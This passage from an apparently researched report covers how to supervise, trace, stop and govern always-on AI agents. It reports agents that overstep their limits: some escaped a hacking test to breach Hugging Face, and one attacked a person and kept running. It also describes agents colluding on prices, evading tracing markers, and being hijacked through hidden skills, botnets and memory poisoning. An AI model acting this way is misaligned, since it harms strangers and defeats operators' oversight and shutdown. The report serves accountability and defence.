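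Most people can afford to run an agent on a separate machine. An old laptop will do, and Cruz mentions rented servers for $5. This protects the operator's own files if something goes wrong, but it does much less to protect strangers. MJ Rathbun also ran on an isolated machine, by its operator's account. To protect other people, an operator has to limit what the agent can send, publish or buy. These limits cost nothing, but they remove some of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

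Some of the advice, such as dividing a network into segments or managing access by job role, assumes an organisation with many staff and systems. Someone running an agent alone has to set the rules, follow them and check their own work. They also have no colleague to take over while they sleep, when an always-on agent is most likely to be working unobserved.

Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for people without technical training. It explains seven risks in plain language, gives steps against each, and comes with an OpenClaw skill that changes the important settings automatically. This is a sensible way to help someone who would never edit a configuration file, but it also requires beginners to trust one more download in a marketplace where they have trouble telling good skills from bad. Wang and colleagues tested a different security skill, a checklist for the agent to follow before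 acting. With one model, it cut harmful actions on a clean installation from 26.7% to 1.7%, but only if the agent loaded it at the start of each session; merely installing it made little difference. Even with the skill loaded, attacks hidden in other skills succeeded 63.8% of the time.

Reviewing what the agent does is the hardest advice to follow. An operator who spent one minute on the record of each default heartbeat would need 48 minutes a day, before looking at any scheduled jobs. Few people would keep this up for an agent that sorts their email. They could instead read only the turns in which the agent acted outside their own machine, provided the software listed those actions reliably and did not depend on the model's own summary.

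Approving actions in advance takes less time per decision, but people tire of it. OpenClaw's maintainers have admitted that many users turn the prompts off. In figures for Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users still supervised the agent, and interrupted it more often, but they had moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. A programmer at a keyboard can work that way, but the operator of an always-on agent often isn't there to notice a problem.

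Anthropic could produce those figures because Claude Code's records pass through its own service. OpenClaw's transcripts stay on operators' machines, so comparable data would have to come from the operators. Researchers could recruit several hundred of them and collect their logs for a few months. For every email, post or payment that affected somebody else, they would record whether the operator saw it beforehand, afterwards or never, and how long the operator took to notice any that went wrong. Volunteers would probably be more careful than the average operator, so the results would overstate how well operators typically supervise their agents.

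## Whether a harmful agent can be traced to its operator

Operators who don't read their agents' records may never learn that an agent has hurt somebody, and those who do learn may prefer to stay anonymous. In either case, the victim has to find the operator. Every view about who should answer for always-on agents depends at some point on whether the victim can do this.

The evidence often exists, but different parties hold it. The victim has the harmful message, the time it arrived and the name of the account that sent it. The model company has its model's inputs and outputs and the customer's account, but it can't tell which of its many sessions led to that message. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of linking these two sets of records "agent attribution".

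### How two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which led to the lawsuit against OpenAI, should have been easy to trace, because a single company ran all the agents and the victim had security staff and detailed records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says investigators had also recovered some of the agents' logs from a third party's machine. They could work out what the intruder had done, but not who was running it. They didn't know which model it used, or whether a company hosted that model or the attacker ran an open-weight one.

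In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and searched Hugging Face for the answers. Two days later a monitoring alert drew its staff's attention to odd behaviour in the test, but nothing connected it to Hugging Face at that point.

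On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

The two investigations were connected because the same few strings of text appeared in both sets of records and OpenAI happened to ask the victim about them. Someone harassed by a stranger's home agent has far fewer records and can't count on the operator getting in touch.

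### How a marker search works

Chocron and colleagues propose creating a matching string on purpose. Their method involves five parties: the operator, the agent, the victim, the model company and an authority. The authority acts for victims, so the model company doesn't have to judge requests from everyone with a complaint about an agent. It might be a police force, a website's abuse team or another accountable organisation that the company has agreed to deal with.

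Suppose an agent keeps sending threatening messages to a small business. The business owner reports the messages, and the authority writes a reply to the agent that contains a marker, such as an invented reference number. Chocron and colleagues call these markers "canaries". When the agent reads the reply, its software passes the text to the model, so the reference number appears in the model company's log beside the operator's account.

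The authority notes when the agent read the reply and asks each participating model company to look for the marker in every session that was active during a short period around that time. A session is one continuous conversation or task. If the company finds the marker, it can warn the operator, suspend the account or, where the law allows, pass the details to the authority. The authority never sees the sessions that didn't match.

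Placing the marker is simple if the agent accepts messages. If the agent only initiates contact itself, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else. An always-on agent may also not collect a reply until its next heartbeat, so the authority might have to search half an hour of sessions or more unless it can tell when the agent opened the message.

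Markers can be exact or based on meaning. An exact marker is a distinctive string that the company can find with an ordinary text search. The search is precise and takes little computing power, but software can accidentally lose the string, such as when a phone agent's speech recognition mishears a code. A meaning-based marker is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The company detects it with a trained classifier.

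Each such property is common, so the authority secretly picks several at random from a longer list and works them into what the agent reads. The company reports sessions that show enough of them, perhaps three out of five. Because some operators will try to evade tracing, Chocron and colleagues chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at it.

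### False matches among a million sessions

A combination of common properties can single out one session if the properties are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a company has one million sessions in the search period and the authority uses four independent markers, each matching 1% of sessions by chance. The chance that an unrelated session matches all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Across a million sessions, the company should expect 0.01 false matches, so about one search in 100 would point to an innocent account. If the company accepted any three of the four markers, it should expect about four false matches per search.

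Independence is a strong assumption, because an angry customer is more likely to mention a refund, set a deadline and write in short sentences. If 1% of sessions involve an angry customer, and each of those sessions has a 50% chance of having each of the other three properties, the expected number of false matches on all four rises from 0.01 to 1,250. Chocron and colleagues measured how often unmarked sessions matched by mistake, rather than assuming that their markers are independent.

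They ran these tests in three settings. The first used 200,000 computer-generated twelve-turn conversations, like those an agent might have with the public. The second used real web pages, with 10,000 chosen to carry markers and about 200,000 left unmarked. In the third, an agent attempted 15 hacking challenges that the researchers had built for the tests.

Exact markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking challenges. On web pages, success depended on whether the agent's software passed the marker on to the model. The best-placed markers in visible text reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another model extracted the page's contents first.

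Meaning-based markers involved a trade-off. The table shows results without evasion, and the last column applies each false-match rate to a million sessions.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | False matches per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
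| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 106,000 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 2,300 |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 36,000 |
| Hacking challenges | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 18,000 |

These rates are far worse than in the worked example, partly because the properties were much more common than 1%. An unmarked hacking session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors. At a company with 1,000 active sessions, the strictest rule for conversations would produce about two false matches, which staff could check by hand. At a company with a million sessions, it would produce about 2,000 and still miss a fifth of the target agents. Chocron and colleagues expect the company to review a ranked list rather than treat every match as guilty, but a list that long is only a starting point. A second search with new markers could shorten it. If chance matches in the two searches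 were independent, only about four in a million sessions would appear on both lists, though heavy users would appear more often.

The figures for hacking are rough because, with 150 unmarked sessions, one false match changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. All the tests took place in a laboratory, not on a model company's live logs.

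With five properties, the more effective of two evasion methods reduced detection to 93.9% on web pages, 71.4% in the hacking challenges and 19.2% in conversations. Evasion also lowered the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in a separate test with six properties. The search should therefore work best against operators who make no effort to hide, but for them a simple exact marker is usually enough.

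### What the search requires and what it finds

A marker search needs a hosted model, a log that still exists, a requester the company trusts and a company willing to cooperate. OpenAI (2025) warns in its government request policy, which took effect in January 2026, that it may not retain records in the normal course of business unless an agency asks it to. It will then preserve them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Anthropic also describes 90-day preservation, which doesn't by itself require disclosure. But it says these requests cover data associated with an account, and before a marker search nobody knows which account to name.

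In the MJ Rathbun case, the agent checked for replies to its comments, so a marker in one of Shambaugh's would probably have reached the model within hours. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage can serve as a marker if it is unique in the period searched, so Shambaugh might not have needed to add a code. But the thread was public and soon became famous, so other people's AI assistants may have read the same comment, and the search would have found their accounts too. A marker works best in a private message because it identifies whoever read it.

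In that case, searching for the text of the attack in the models' outputs from before it was published might have been better, because hardly anyone but its author could have had the text then. The authority would still have had to ask several companies, because the operator switched between their models.

Investigators have already used text from chatbot conversations to find the account it came from. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an investigation into websites that distributed child sexual abuse material. A man who ran them told an undercover officer about his use of ChatGPT, including specific prompts and responses. The US government then obtained a warrant for the account where that text appeared, and OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considered a false match highly unlikely because the warrant specified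 long and unusual responses.

Even a correct match identifies an account rather than a person. The account may have a real name and a payment card, or it may belong to a reseller with thousands of customers. As with a registered identifier, the operator may also be the victim of a stolen key or a hijacked agent. The company should therefore investigate before closing an account, although it could pause one that was still sending threats.

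### What an OpenClaw machine contains

Investigators can learn much more if they get hold of the machine the agent runs on. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed a version of OpenClaw from early February on a virtual machine. They gave it a series of tasks and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one.

The session transcripts were the most useful files. They contain timestamped records of the operator's messages, the agent's actions and the results. Messages sent through Telegram can also include the sender's name and user number. Other files hold the current settings, several earlier versions, the scheduled jobs and a record of each run. The machine also stores the operator's credentials for model companies, which could confirm that the machine is linked to an account found by a marker search.

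Deleting a session in OpenClaw renames its transcript file but doesn't erase it. OpenClaw also keeps separate technical logs, but each time it starts logging, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. If a log lists an action that is missing from the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript, but investigators will usually arrive too late to compare the two.

With these files, an investigator can trace a harmful action to what prompted it, such as an operator's message, a scheduled job or a note in the agent's memory. Gruber and Hilgert distinguish actions the user ordered, actions the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction and actions it began on its own. Some actions cannot be classified. MJ Rathbun's transcripts, if intact, might help show who wrote "Don't stand down" in the persona file, because they would include an edit by the agent but not one the operator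 made in a text editor.

Even a machine that nobody had tampered with would hold an incomplete record. OpenClaw doesn't save the exact text sent to the model each time, and the leading model companies provide only summaries of a model's reasoning. Repeating the original request may not reproduce what happened either. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its heartbeat checklist. The operator also controls the files, and could alter them, until investigators arrive. MJ Rathbun's operator had six days before posting a statement, and nobody has seized the machine since.

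### Who may search everyone's sessions

To find one agent, a model company has to search the sessions of everyone who used its models at the time. Searching for an exact string exposes little, because the computer only checks for that string. A search that returns 2,000 false matches is much more intrusive if staff then read the conversations to decide which account is responsible.

The same technique could identify people who have done nothing wrong. A government could easily find dissidents by putting a marker on a web page that carries censored news or discusses a banned protest, then asking for every account whose agent read it. Chocron and colleagues would therefore limit searches to authorised requesters with a legitimate reason, restrict how many they can make and keep a record for auditors. They also want the company to review each result before anyone acts on it.

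In the United States, the police would probably need a warrant. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and responses count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives user content to American law enforcement. Its policy also says that a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a request for a marker search can't do in advance. The 2025 warrant suggests that text found in only one account may be specific enough, but a set of common properties would be a weaker basis for a warrant.

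Warrants for phone locations raise a similar problem. Police have used them to ask Google who was near a crime at a certain time. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get a person's location history from a company. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The ruling is about phones, and Pfefferkorn expected years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

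She warns that such requests can multiply. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. OpenAI still receives few government requests for user content, but its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. If model companies responded as Google did, they would protect their users but make marker searches impossible.

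A private victim who wants to sue has a different route. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a process for civil requests. The company notifies users before disclosing their data where the law allows and it considers notice appropriate, so the operator could object in court. American law generally prevents a civil subpoena from obtaining the contents of communications, but a victim mainly needs a name and address. The victim would still have to know which account to ask about, so an authority or a cooperative company would need to run the search first.

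A reasonable rule would let a company search when a vetted requester has evidence that a particular agent did harm and can show that few others will have read the marker. For each search, the company would record who asked, the alleged harm, the marker, the period searched, the number of matches and what it did about them. Threats against a person could justify a search that an unwanted advert would not. The company could keep the search secret while it was under way and tell the operator before giving anyone their name.

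### Operators who run the model themselves

If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no model company has logs to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their method. The method does cover agents whose operators rent an open-weight model from a hosting service, since that service can also keep logs.

The more an operator has to hide, the more reason it has to run a local model, but Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators prefer hosted models because they are more capable. The researchers cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers accept the risk of being traced, but not how many avoid it by running local models, whose misuse is harder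 to discover. Open-weight models can also do demanding work. Hugging Face used one on its own computers to analyse the July intrusion, after hosted models had refused to process the attack data.

An agent with a local model still leaves traces. It needs an internet connection, and an account to post on a website, and it may rent a server or spend money. Investigators can follow the resulting records from one company to the next, as they do with an anonymous human. Chocron and colleagues consider such methods sufficient for individual cases but too slow for large numbers of them. An identifier carried by the agent would make tracing faster, but only if the operator had registered it honestly.

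If investigators reach the machine, a local model may leave them better evidence than a hosted one. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model returns, and some models return all of it. But with a local model, no outside company would have a copy, so an operator who wiped the disk before investigators arrived could destroy the only record of what they had told the agent to do.

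## Whether an agent can be stopped when its operator does not stop it

A victim who finds the operator still has to get the agent stopped. The agent MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh, although its operator could have switched it off in minutes. Another operator might refuse, ignore the request or be dead. Other parties would then have to cut off something the agent needs, such as its model, server, accounts or money.

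| Who can act | How fast | On what authority | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes, once they decide to | Their control of the machine and accounts | Work the agent passed to other programs; access that nobody withdrew |
| Model company | At once | Its contract with the customer | The agent, if it has another model to use |
| Hosting company | At once for some breaches; often a day or more after a complaint | Its contract, or a legal order | Agents at home, or a copy on another server |
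| Service where the agent acts | Minutes, once staff decide to | Its terms of service, or a legal duty to remove illegal material | The agent, on every other service |
| Bank or payment company | From the next payment | Its contract, or a court order | Anything already paid for; a local model |

### Why one off switch may not be enough

Even an operator who wants to stop an OpenClaw agent may fail at the first attempt. Telling it to stop can fail, as Yue found when an agent kept deleting email. Killing the gateway's process can also fail, because the operating system may treat this as a crash and restart the gateway with its scheduled jobs intact. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent may also have passed work to another agent or started a program that runs without it.

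Besides shutting down the gateway, the operator should therefore cancel the jobs and withdraw the agent's access to other services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking an agent's access and removing its identity. A revoked identity may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems, so it remains a dormant risk. On consumer platforms the user starts the removal, so the identity may stay in place if the user has lost interest.

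If an operator refuses to stop an agent, a court can order them to and punish them if they disobey. American courts can issue urgent orders within days, but they rarely forbid future speech before a full trial. A company would therefore have a better chance of getting a quick order if an agent was attacking its servers than a person would if an agent was defaming them. Neither could enforce an order against an operator they couldn't find.

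A model company can act faster by banning the operator's account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls this power a kill switch, because an agent that relies on the company's model halts instantly without it. The operator can restart the agent by connecting a different model, as OpenClaw users could after Google's and Anthropic's restrictions. An operator who has lost interest won't do that, so a ban should stop a neglected agent for good unless the operator set up a fallback model in advance. Any programs the agent has already started may keep running.

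### Hosting companies and internet providers

Hosting companies can switch off a rented server without understanding what the agent on it is doing. Large firms have started hosting agents. Forkast reports that Cloudways, part of DigitalOcean, now offers hosting for OpenClaw and Hermes.

OneClickClaw, which rents out servers for OpenClaw, publishes a list of what leads it to warn or suspend customers. Most are technical signs of abuse, such as cryptocurrency mining, floods of connections or probing other computers for a way in. The company suspends customers for mining immediately, without an email. An abusive message sent through an ordinary email account would produce none of these signs, so the company would have to learn of it from a complaint or a police request, both of which are also on the list. OneClickClaw's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes customers responsible for what their agents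 do and requires them to correct harmful behaviour as soon as they know about it.

Advin Servers, another hosting company, gives customers 24 hours to answer an abuse complaint and suspends the server if they don't. The company says it has to protect the reputation of its internet addresses, which it borrows from other firms. The rule works well against neglected agents, because an absent operator won't answer, but less well against an operator who replies promptly and changes nothing.

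Published rules don't show how hosting companies handle complaints, and researchers rarely get to see the companies' internal records. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyzes the records of one hosting company, which Dutch investigators seized in 2020. The company had received about 1.3 million abuse reports in nine years. The researchers could link only 2.6% of them to a notice to the customer responsible, with a median delay of 48 hours. Notifying a customer also doesn't mean that the company stopped the abuse.

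Bijmans and colleagues studied this company because it was notorious for tolerating abuse, so its figures are weak evidence about hosting companies in general. Copyright complaints also lower the average, because they made up 77% of the reports and the company passed on 0.4% of them, compared with 46% of reports about child sexual abuse material. The study is more useful for showing that the company often ignored individual complainants but reacted to the police and to Spamhaus, an organisation whose blocklists many email systems use to reject messages. In 2011 the company told a customer that it hadn't cared about the first listings, but that Spamhaus had now blocked all its addresses and thousands of people couldn't send email.

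A person harassed by an agent has no such power over a hosting company. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to reports from approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers. A body that collected complaints about agents could apply for that status, but the rule covers platforms that publish users' material, not companies that only rent out servers.

The victim may also not know which hosting company to contact. The service where the agent acted can see the internet address it connected from, and could forward a complaint to the company that owns the address without telling the victim anything. This would be faster than a lawsuit.

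An agent in someone's home has no hosting company, so the nearest equivalent is the household's internet provider. Providers have experience of cleaning up home devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which a European provider randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider cut 40 customers off from almost all websites until they reported a fix, asked for help or had waited 30 days. It only emailed another 40, and told 43 nothing for two weeks. After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had clean devices, compared with 77% of those who got an email and 74% of those who heard nothing, so the email made no measurable difference. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5% had another infection in the following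 five months. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) reports a similar pattern among customers whose servers were open to misuse, with 87% of those in quarantine fixing the problem, against 76% of those who only got an email. Quarantine might therefore work on operators who don't know what their agents are doing. But unlike the owners of infected devices, operators installed the software on purpose and may want to keep it. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but OpenClaw starts again with its schedule intact. The provider also relied on outside monitors that recognise Mirai's distinctive traffic, and an agent's encrypted connections look much like ordinary traffic. Çetin and colleagues doubted that quarantine would spread even for Mirai, because providers have little incentive to pay for it.

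### Blocked accounts and unpaid bills

When the operator does not act, only the service where an agent published something can take it down. Switching off MJ Rathbun's machine would have left the attack on Shambaugh online. The service can also block the agent's account, but only on its own site.

Cutting off an agent's funding also stops it, but more slowly. The hourly heartbeat priced earlier at $216 a month uses about $7 a day, so $50 of prepaid credit would last a week if nobody topped it up. If the model company charges a card automatically, the agent can run until the card expires or is cancelled. The operator can cancel the card at any time, and so can a bank that suspects fraud, but a stranger would normally need a court order. An agent that uses a local model on a home computer costs little beyond electricity, and a power company will not disconnect a household over an offensive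 blog post.

Stopping payment also affects more than the agent. The same card may pay for the operator's phone, and the same rented server may run a small business's website. A bank cannot judge whether an agent defamed somebody. Payment companies are better suited to stopping agents that steal or spend money, because they can see those transactions.

### Agents whose operators have gone

An agent can keep running after its operator stops overseeing it. The operator may switch to another tool, lose access to a rented server or die, while timers keep triggering the agent and its bills are still charged to a card. No one appears to have counted these neglected agents. Internet scans like Censys's can find an open gateway but can't show whether anyone still reads its messages.

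Model companies could estimate how many agents have been abandoned by searching for OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt and counting the accounts that have sent it for months without any message from a person. Hosting companies could count busy servers whose customers haven't logged in for a long time. Both counts would include some satisfied operators who had left a useful agent alone, so they would give an upper limit on how many of the accounts or servers they covered had been abandoned.

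Many neglected agents will probably stop by themselves, because payment cards expire, sign-ins lapse, and OpenClaw disables a scheduled job after repeated errors. But most always-on agents are less than a year old, so few of their operators' cards will have expired yet. Until it stops, a neglected agent may go without security updates, and nobody will notice if an attacker takes it over.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this problem through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then imagine ways to defeat their own rules. Thieves fake an owner's death to inherit valuable agents, and eventually an agent invents a human owner and inherits itself. The exercise provides no evidence about how often operators disappear, but it shows that ownership rules depend on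 reliable checks of who is alive and who is human.

For ordinary self-hosted agents, a simpler measure would be for the gateway to pause all its timers if the operator had sent no message for, say, 30 days, and restart them when the operator replied to a reminder. OpenClaw skips heartbeats for some reasons, such as a blank checklist, but not because of a long silence from the operator. Some people would find the reminder a nuisance, and anyone could turn it off. But neglectful operators are the least likely to change a default, so the pause would apply to most of the people it was meant for.

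### Agents on infrastructure that resists intervention

Some developers deliberately put agents where no single person or company can stop them. They use blockchains, which are records that thousands of independent computers maintain together. A program on a blockchain, called a smart contract, runs as written unless its code allows somebody to change it. Developers may combine this with secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer's processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter.

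Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call a system's resistance to outside intervention its "infrastructural hardness". They measure it by asking who can decisively intervene when something has to stop. The cloud company can stop an agent on an ordinary cloud server, however clever the agent is. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous for its cryptocurrency holdings, was harder to stop, but X could have suspended the account it used to reach the public. Hu and Rong put Spore.fun near the hardest end of the scale. In this experiment, agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and produce new agents.

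Even a system that is very hard to stop can be changed if enough people agree to change it. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw to take money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the network's participants adopted new software that returned the money, while a minority kept using the old version as a separate currency. The rescue took about a month and split the community, so few victims of an agent could expect a similar rescue.

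### The two gaps

In a second paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), Hu and Rong describe two ways law can fail to control such agents. In the "accountability gap", nobody can identify a person to hold responsible. In the "incapacitation gap", the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can't change or stop the system. Hu and Rong think either gap is enough to defeat rules that work by telling somebody what to do.

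Having no one to hold responsible for an agent is a separate problem from having no one able to stop it. If an operator dies without leaving a name, there is effectively no one to hold responsible, but if the agent runs on an ordinary rented server, the hosting company can still turn the server off. The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues would give victims an owner to sue. As Hu and Rong point out, it would not solve the problem of stopping the agent, because punishing the owner wouldn't halt an agent that the owner had no power to halt.

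Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides who sent cryptocurrency to whom. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The service kept running, but Hu and Rong also cite research showing that US sanctions sharply reduced its use, because the companies people used to reach it complied. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not treat the service's unchangeable smart contracts as anyone's property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

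Tornado Cash is also an imperfect comparison for an AI agent. It is a fixed program that needs no decisions or maintenance, and its users pay for each transaction. A language model is far too large to run on a blockchain in the same way, so it needs powerful computers, whose owners can unplug them even if they can't see what is running. An agent that can move to another computer may survive this, but it still has to pay for the new one.

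Because commands may not work, Hu and Rong want to build limits into the infrastructure, much as a crash barrier restrains every driver whether or not they know the law. A network might cap the resources any agent can use. Hu and Rong add that people must be able to understand and challenge such limits, or the engineers who write them would hold unaccountable power. However, people choose these networks because the networks are hard to control. Somebody would have to persuade or compel the builders to adopt the limits, so the approach would still depend on getting identifiable people to comply, though fewer of them.

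### How many exist, and how much help they need

Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who worked with these agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. Many of the builders wanted agents without human control because they distrusted humans. For example, if only the agent holds the keys to a fund, its developer can't steal the money. But the interviews show that people still control much of what keeps these agents running. One developer said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (their connections to outside services). Another accepted legal responsibility for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running.

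Hu and colleagues interviewed mostly builders with a stake in the technology, and did not test their claims by trying to stop any agents. These builders have reason to exaggerate how independent their agents are, which makes their admissions of dependence more believable. The interviewees also said that even when a shutdown seems to work, it is very hard to prove that the agent has stopped permanently and won't start again somewhere else.

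Accounts conflict on whether Spore.fun's agents can be stopped. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that even the original developers can't terminate them. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch, which stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) also describes a rule under which agents "die" when their value drops too low. Both accounts could be true if nobody can stop an agent at will but a rule written in advance can. In that case the switch offers victims little protection, because it depends on an agent's market value and not its conduct, so an agent that made money by defrauding people would keep running.

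Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had deployed thousands of decentralised agents. That figure covers a loosely defined group, and many of these agents rely on ordinary companies for their models or social media accounts. Nobody seems to have counted the agents that no one can stop. Papers by Hu and various co-authors repeatedly cite Spore.fun as the extreme case, which suggests that there are few others.

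Technical faults can also require human intervention. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) ran an experimental agent on a blockchain's test network for 2.36 days, and it had to be resumed from its host computer twice. Suzuki acknowledges that the computer's operator could have halted or seized the agent. This was a single run of a tiny neural network, not a language model, so it can't establish a failure rate.

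An agent freezes if it runs out of money, but Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can revive it later by sending more. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can make that harder by freezing the coins in a particular wallet, and trading sites can do so by refusing to list an agent's token. These measures only work against agents that need those coins or sites.

How long such an agent could last without human help depends mostly on whether it can support itself financially. In April, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence that any agent could do so for long, and noted that people still usually supply the computing power and accounts. It cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, where the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time. Agents have since become better at this work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude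 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, though the test doesn't require an agent to find clients, get paid or cover its costs. An agent that used Fable to earn money would still depend on Anthropic, which could close its account.

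## Harm that arises from many separately run agents together

Stopping one agent helps little if thousands of others are doing the same thing. Suppose 5,000 people ask their agents to plan a holiday, and each agent emails the same small museum a polite question about tickets. If each answer takes two minutes, the museum has about 167 hours of work, roughly a month for one full-time employee. Yet no operator has been careless and no message breaks a rule, so a court that examined the operators one at a time would find nothing wrong.

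Liability law, usage policies and hosting companies' abuse rules mostly address one agent's conduct at a time, so they can miss harm that results only from the combined conduct of many agents. Such harm can arise because agents share a fault, copy behaviour from one another, or compete for something limited, such as the museum's time.

### The same fault everywhere at once

Suppose 100,000 agents each fail independently on 0.1% of days. About 100 will fail on an average day, and the total will rarely fall outside 70 to 130. If the failures instead come from a faulty software update that 30% of operators install, 30,000 agents fail at once.

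If a faulty update caused 30,000 failures at once every 300 days, the average would still be 100 failures a day, and each operator would still face an average daily risk of 0.1%. An insurer could charge the same fair premium in both cases, but with faulty updates it would need enough money to pay 30,000 claims at once. A bank that can reverse 100 mistaken payments a day would also struggle to reverse 30,000 at once.

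Operators who follow the usual advice and update promptly would be the most exposed to a faulty update. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, whose owners had done nothing wrong. OpenClaw's maintainers could limit such an accident by sending each update to 1% of operators first. In the example, about 300 agents would fail before the maintainers withdrew the update.

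Agents that use the same model can also make the same choice without any update. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents, all started together on one model, gave their copy of a project the same name. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all use Claude. But mixing models may help less than hoped. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

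Agents that behave similarly can hurt people even when each one does what its operator wanted. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices for competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Customers would pay more, but American competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and none of the sellers would have made one.

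Attackers can exploit a shared weakness too. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026) found that an attacker might assemble one from separately run agents without contacting any of their operators. The researchers' code ran in 40% to 100% of trials with OpenClaw, depending on the model, and in all trials with two smaller alternatives, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw. Attacks on coding assistants succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials.

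The researchers chose the requests behind these rates, ran only 10 or 20 trials for each combination, and used a version of OpenClaw from March. Spira and colleagues did not build a botnet, and they told the affected companies before publishing. The results show that one weakness can affect products from several companies, so an operator who switches software may not escape it. They don't show how many home agents an attacker could capture.

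### How behaviour spreads from agent to agent

How far a behaviour spreads depends on how many other agents pick it up from each agent that has it. If an agent passes an idea to 20 others and 4% adopt it, each case leads to 0.8 new ones, and the spread dies out after about five cases on average. If 10% adopt it, each case leads to two more, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 cases. A modest increase in the adoption rate can therefore turn a small problem into a large one.

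*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines always-on agents that browse social platforms during their heartbeat, which runs in the background. Votes and pinned posts on these platforms lend some content extra authority. An agent may save what it reads to memory and act on it days later, when its operator has no reason to connect the action to that content.

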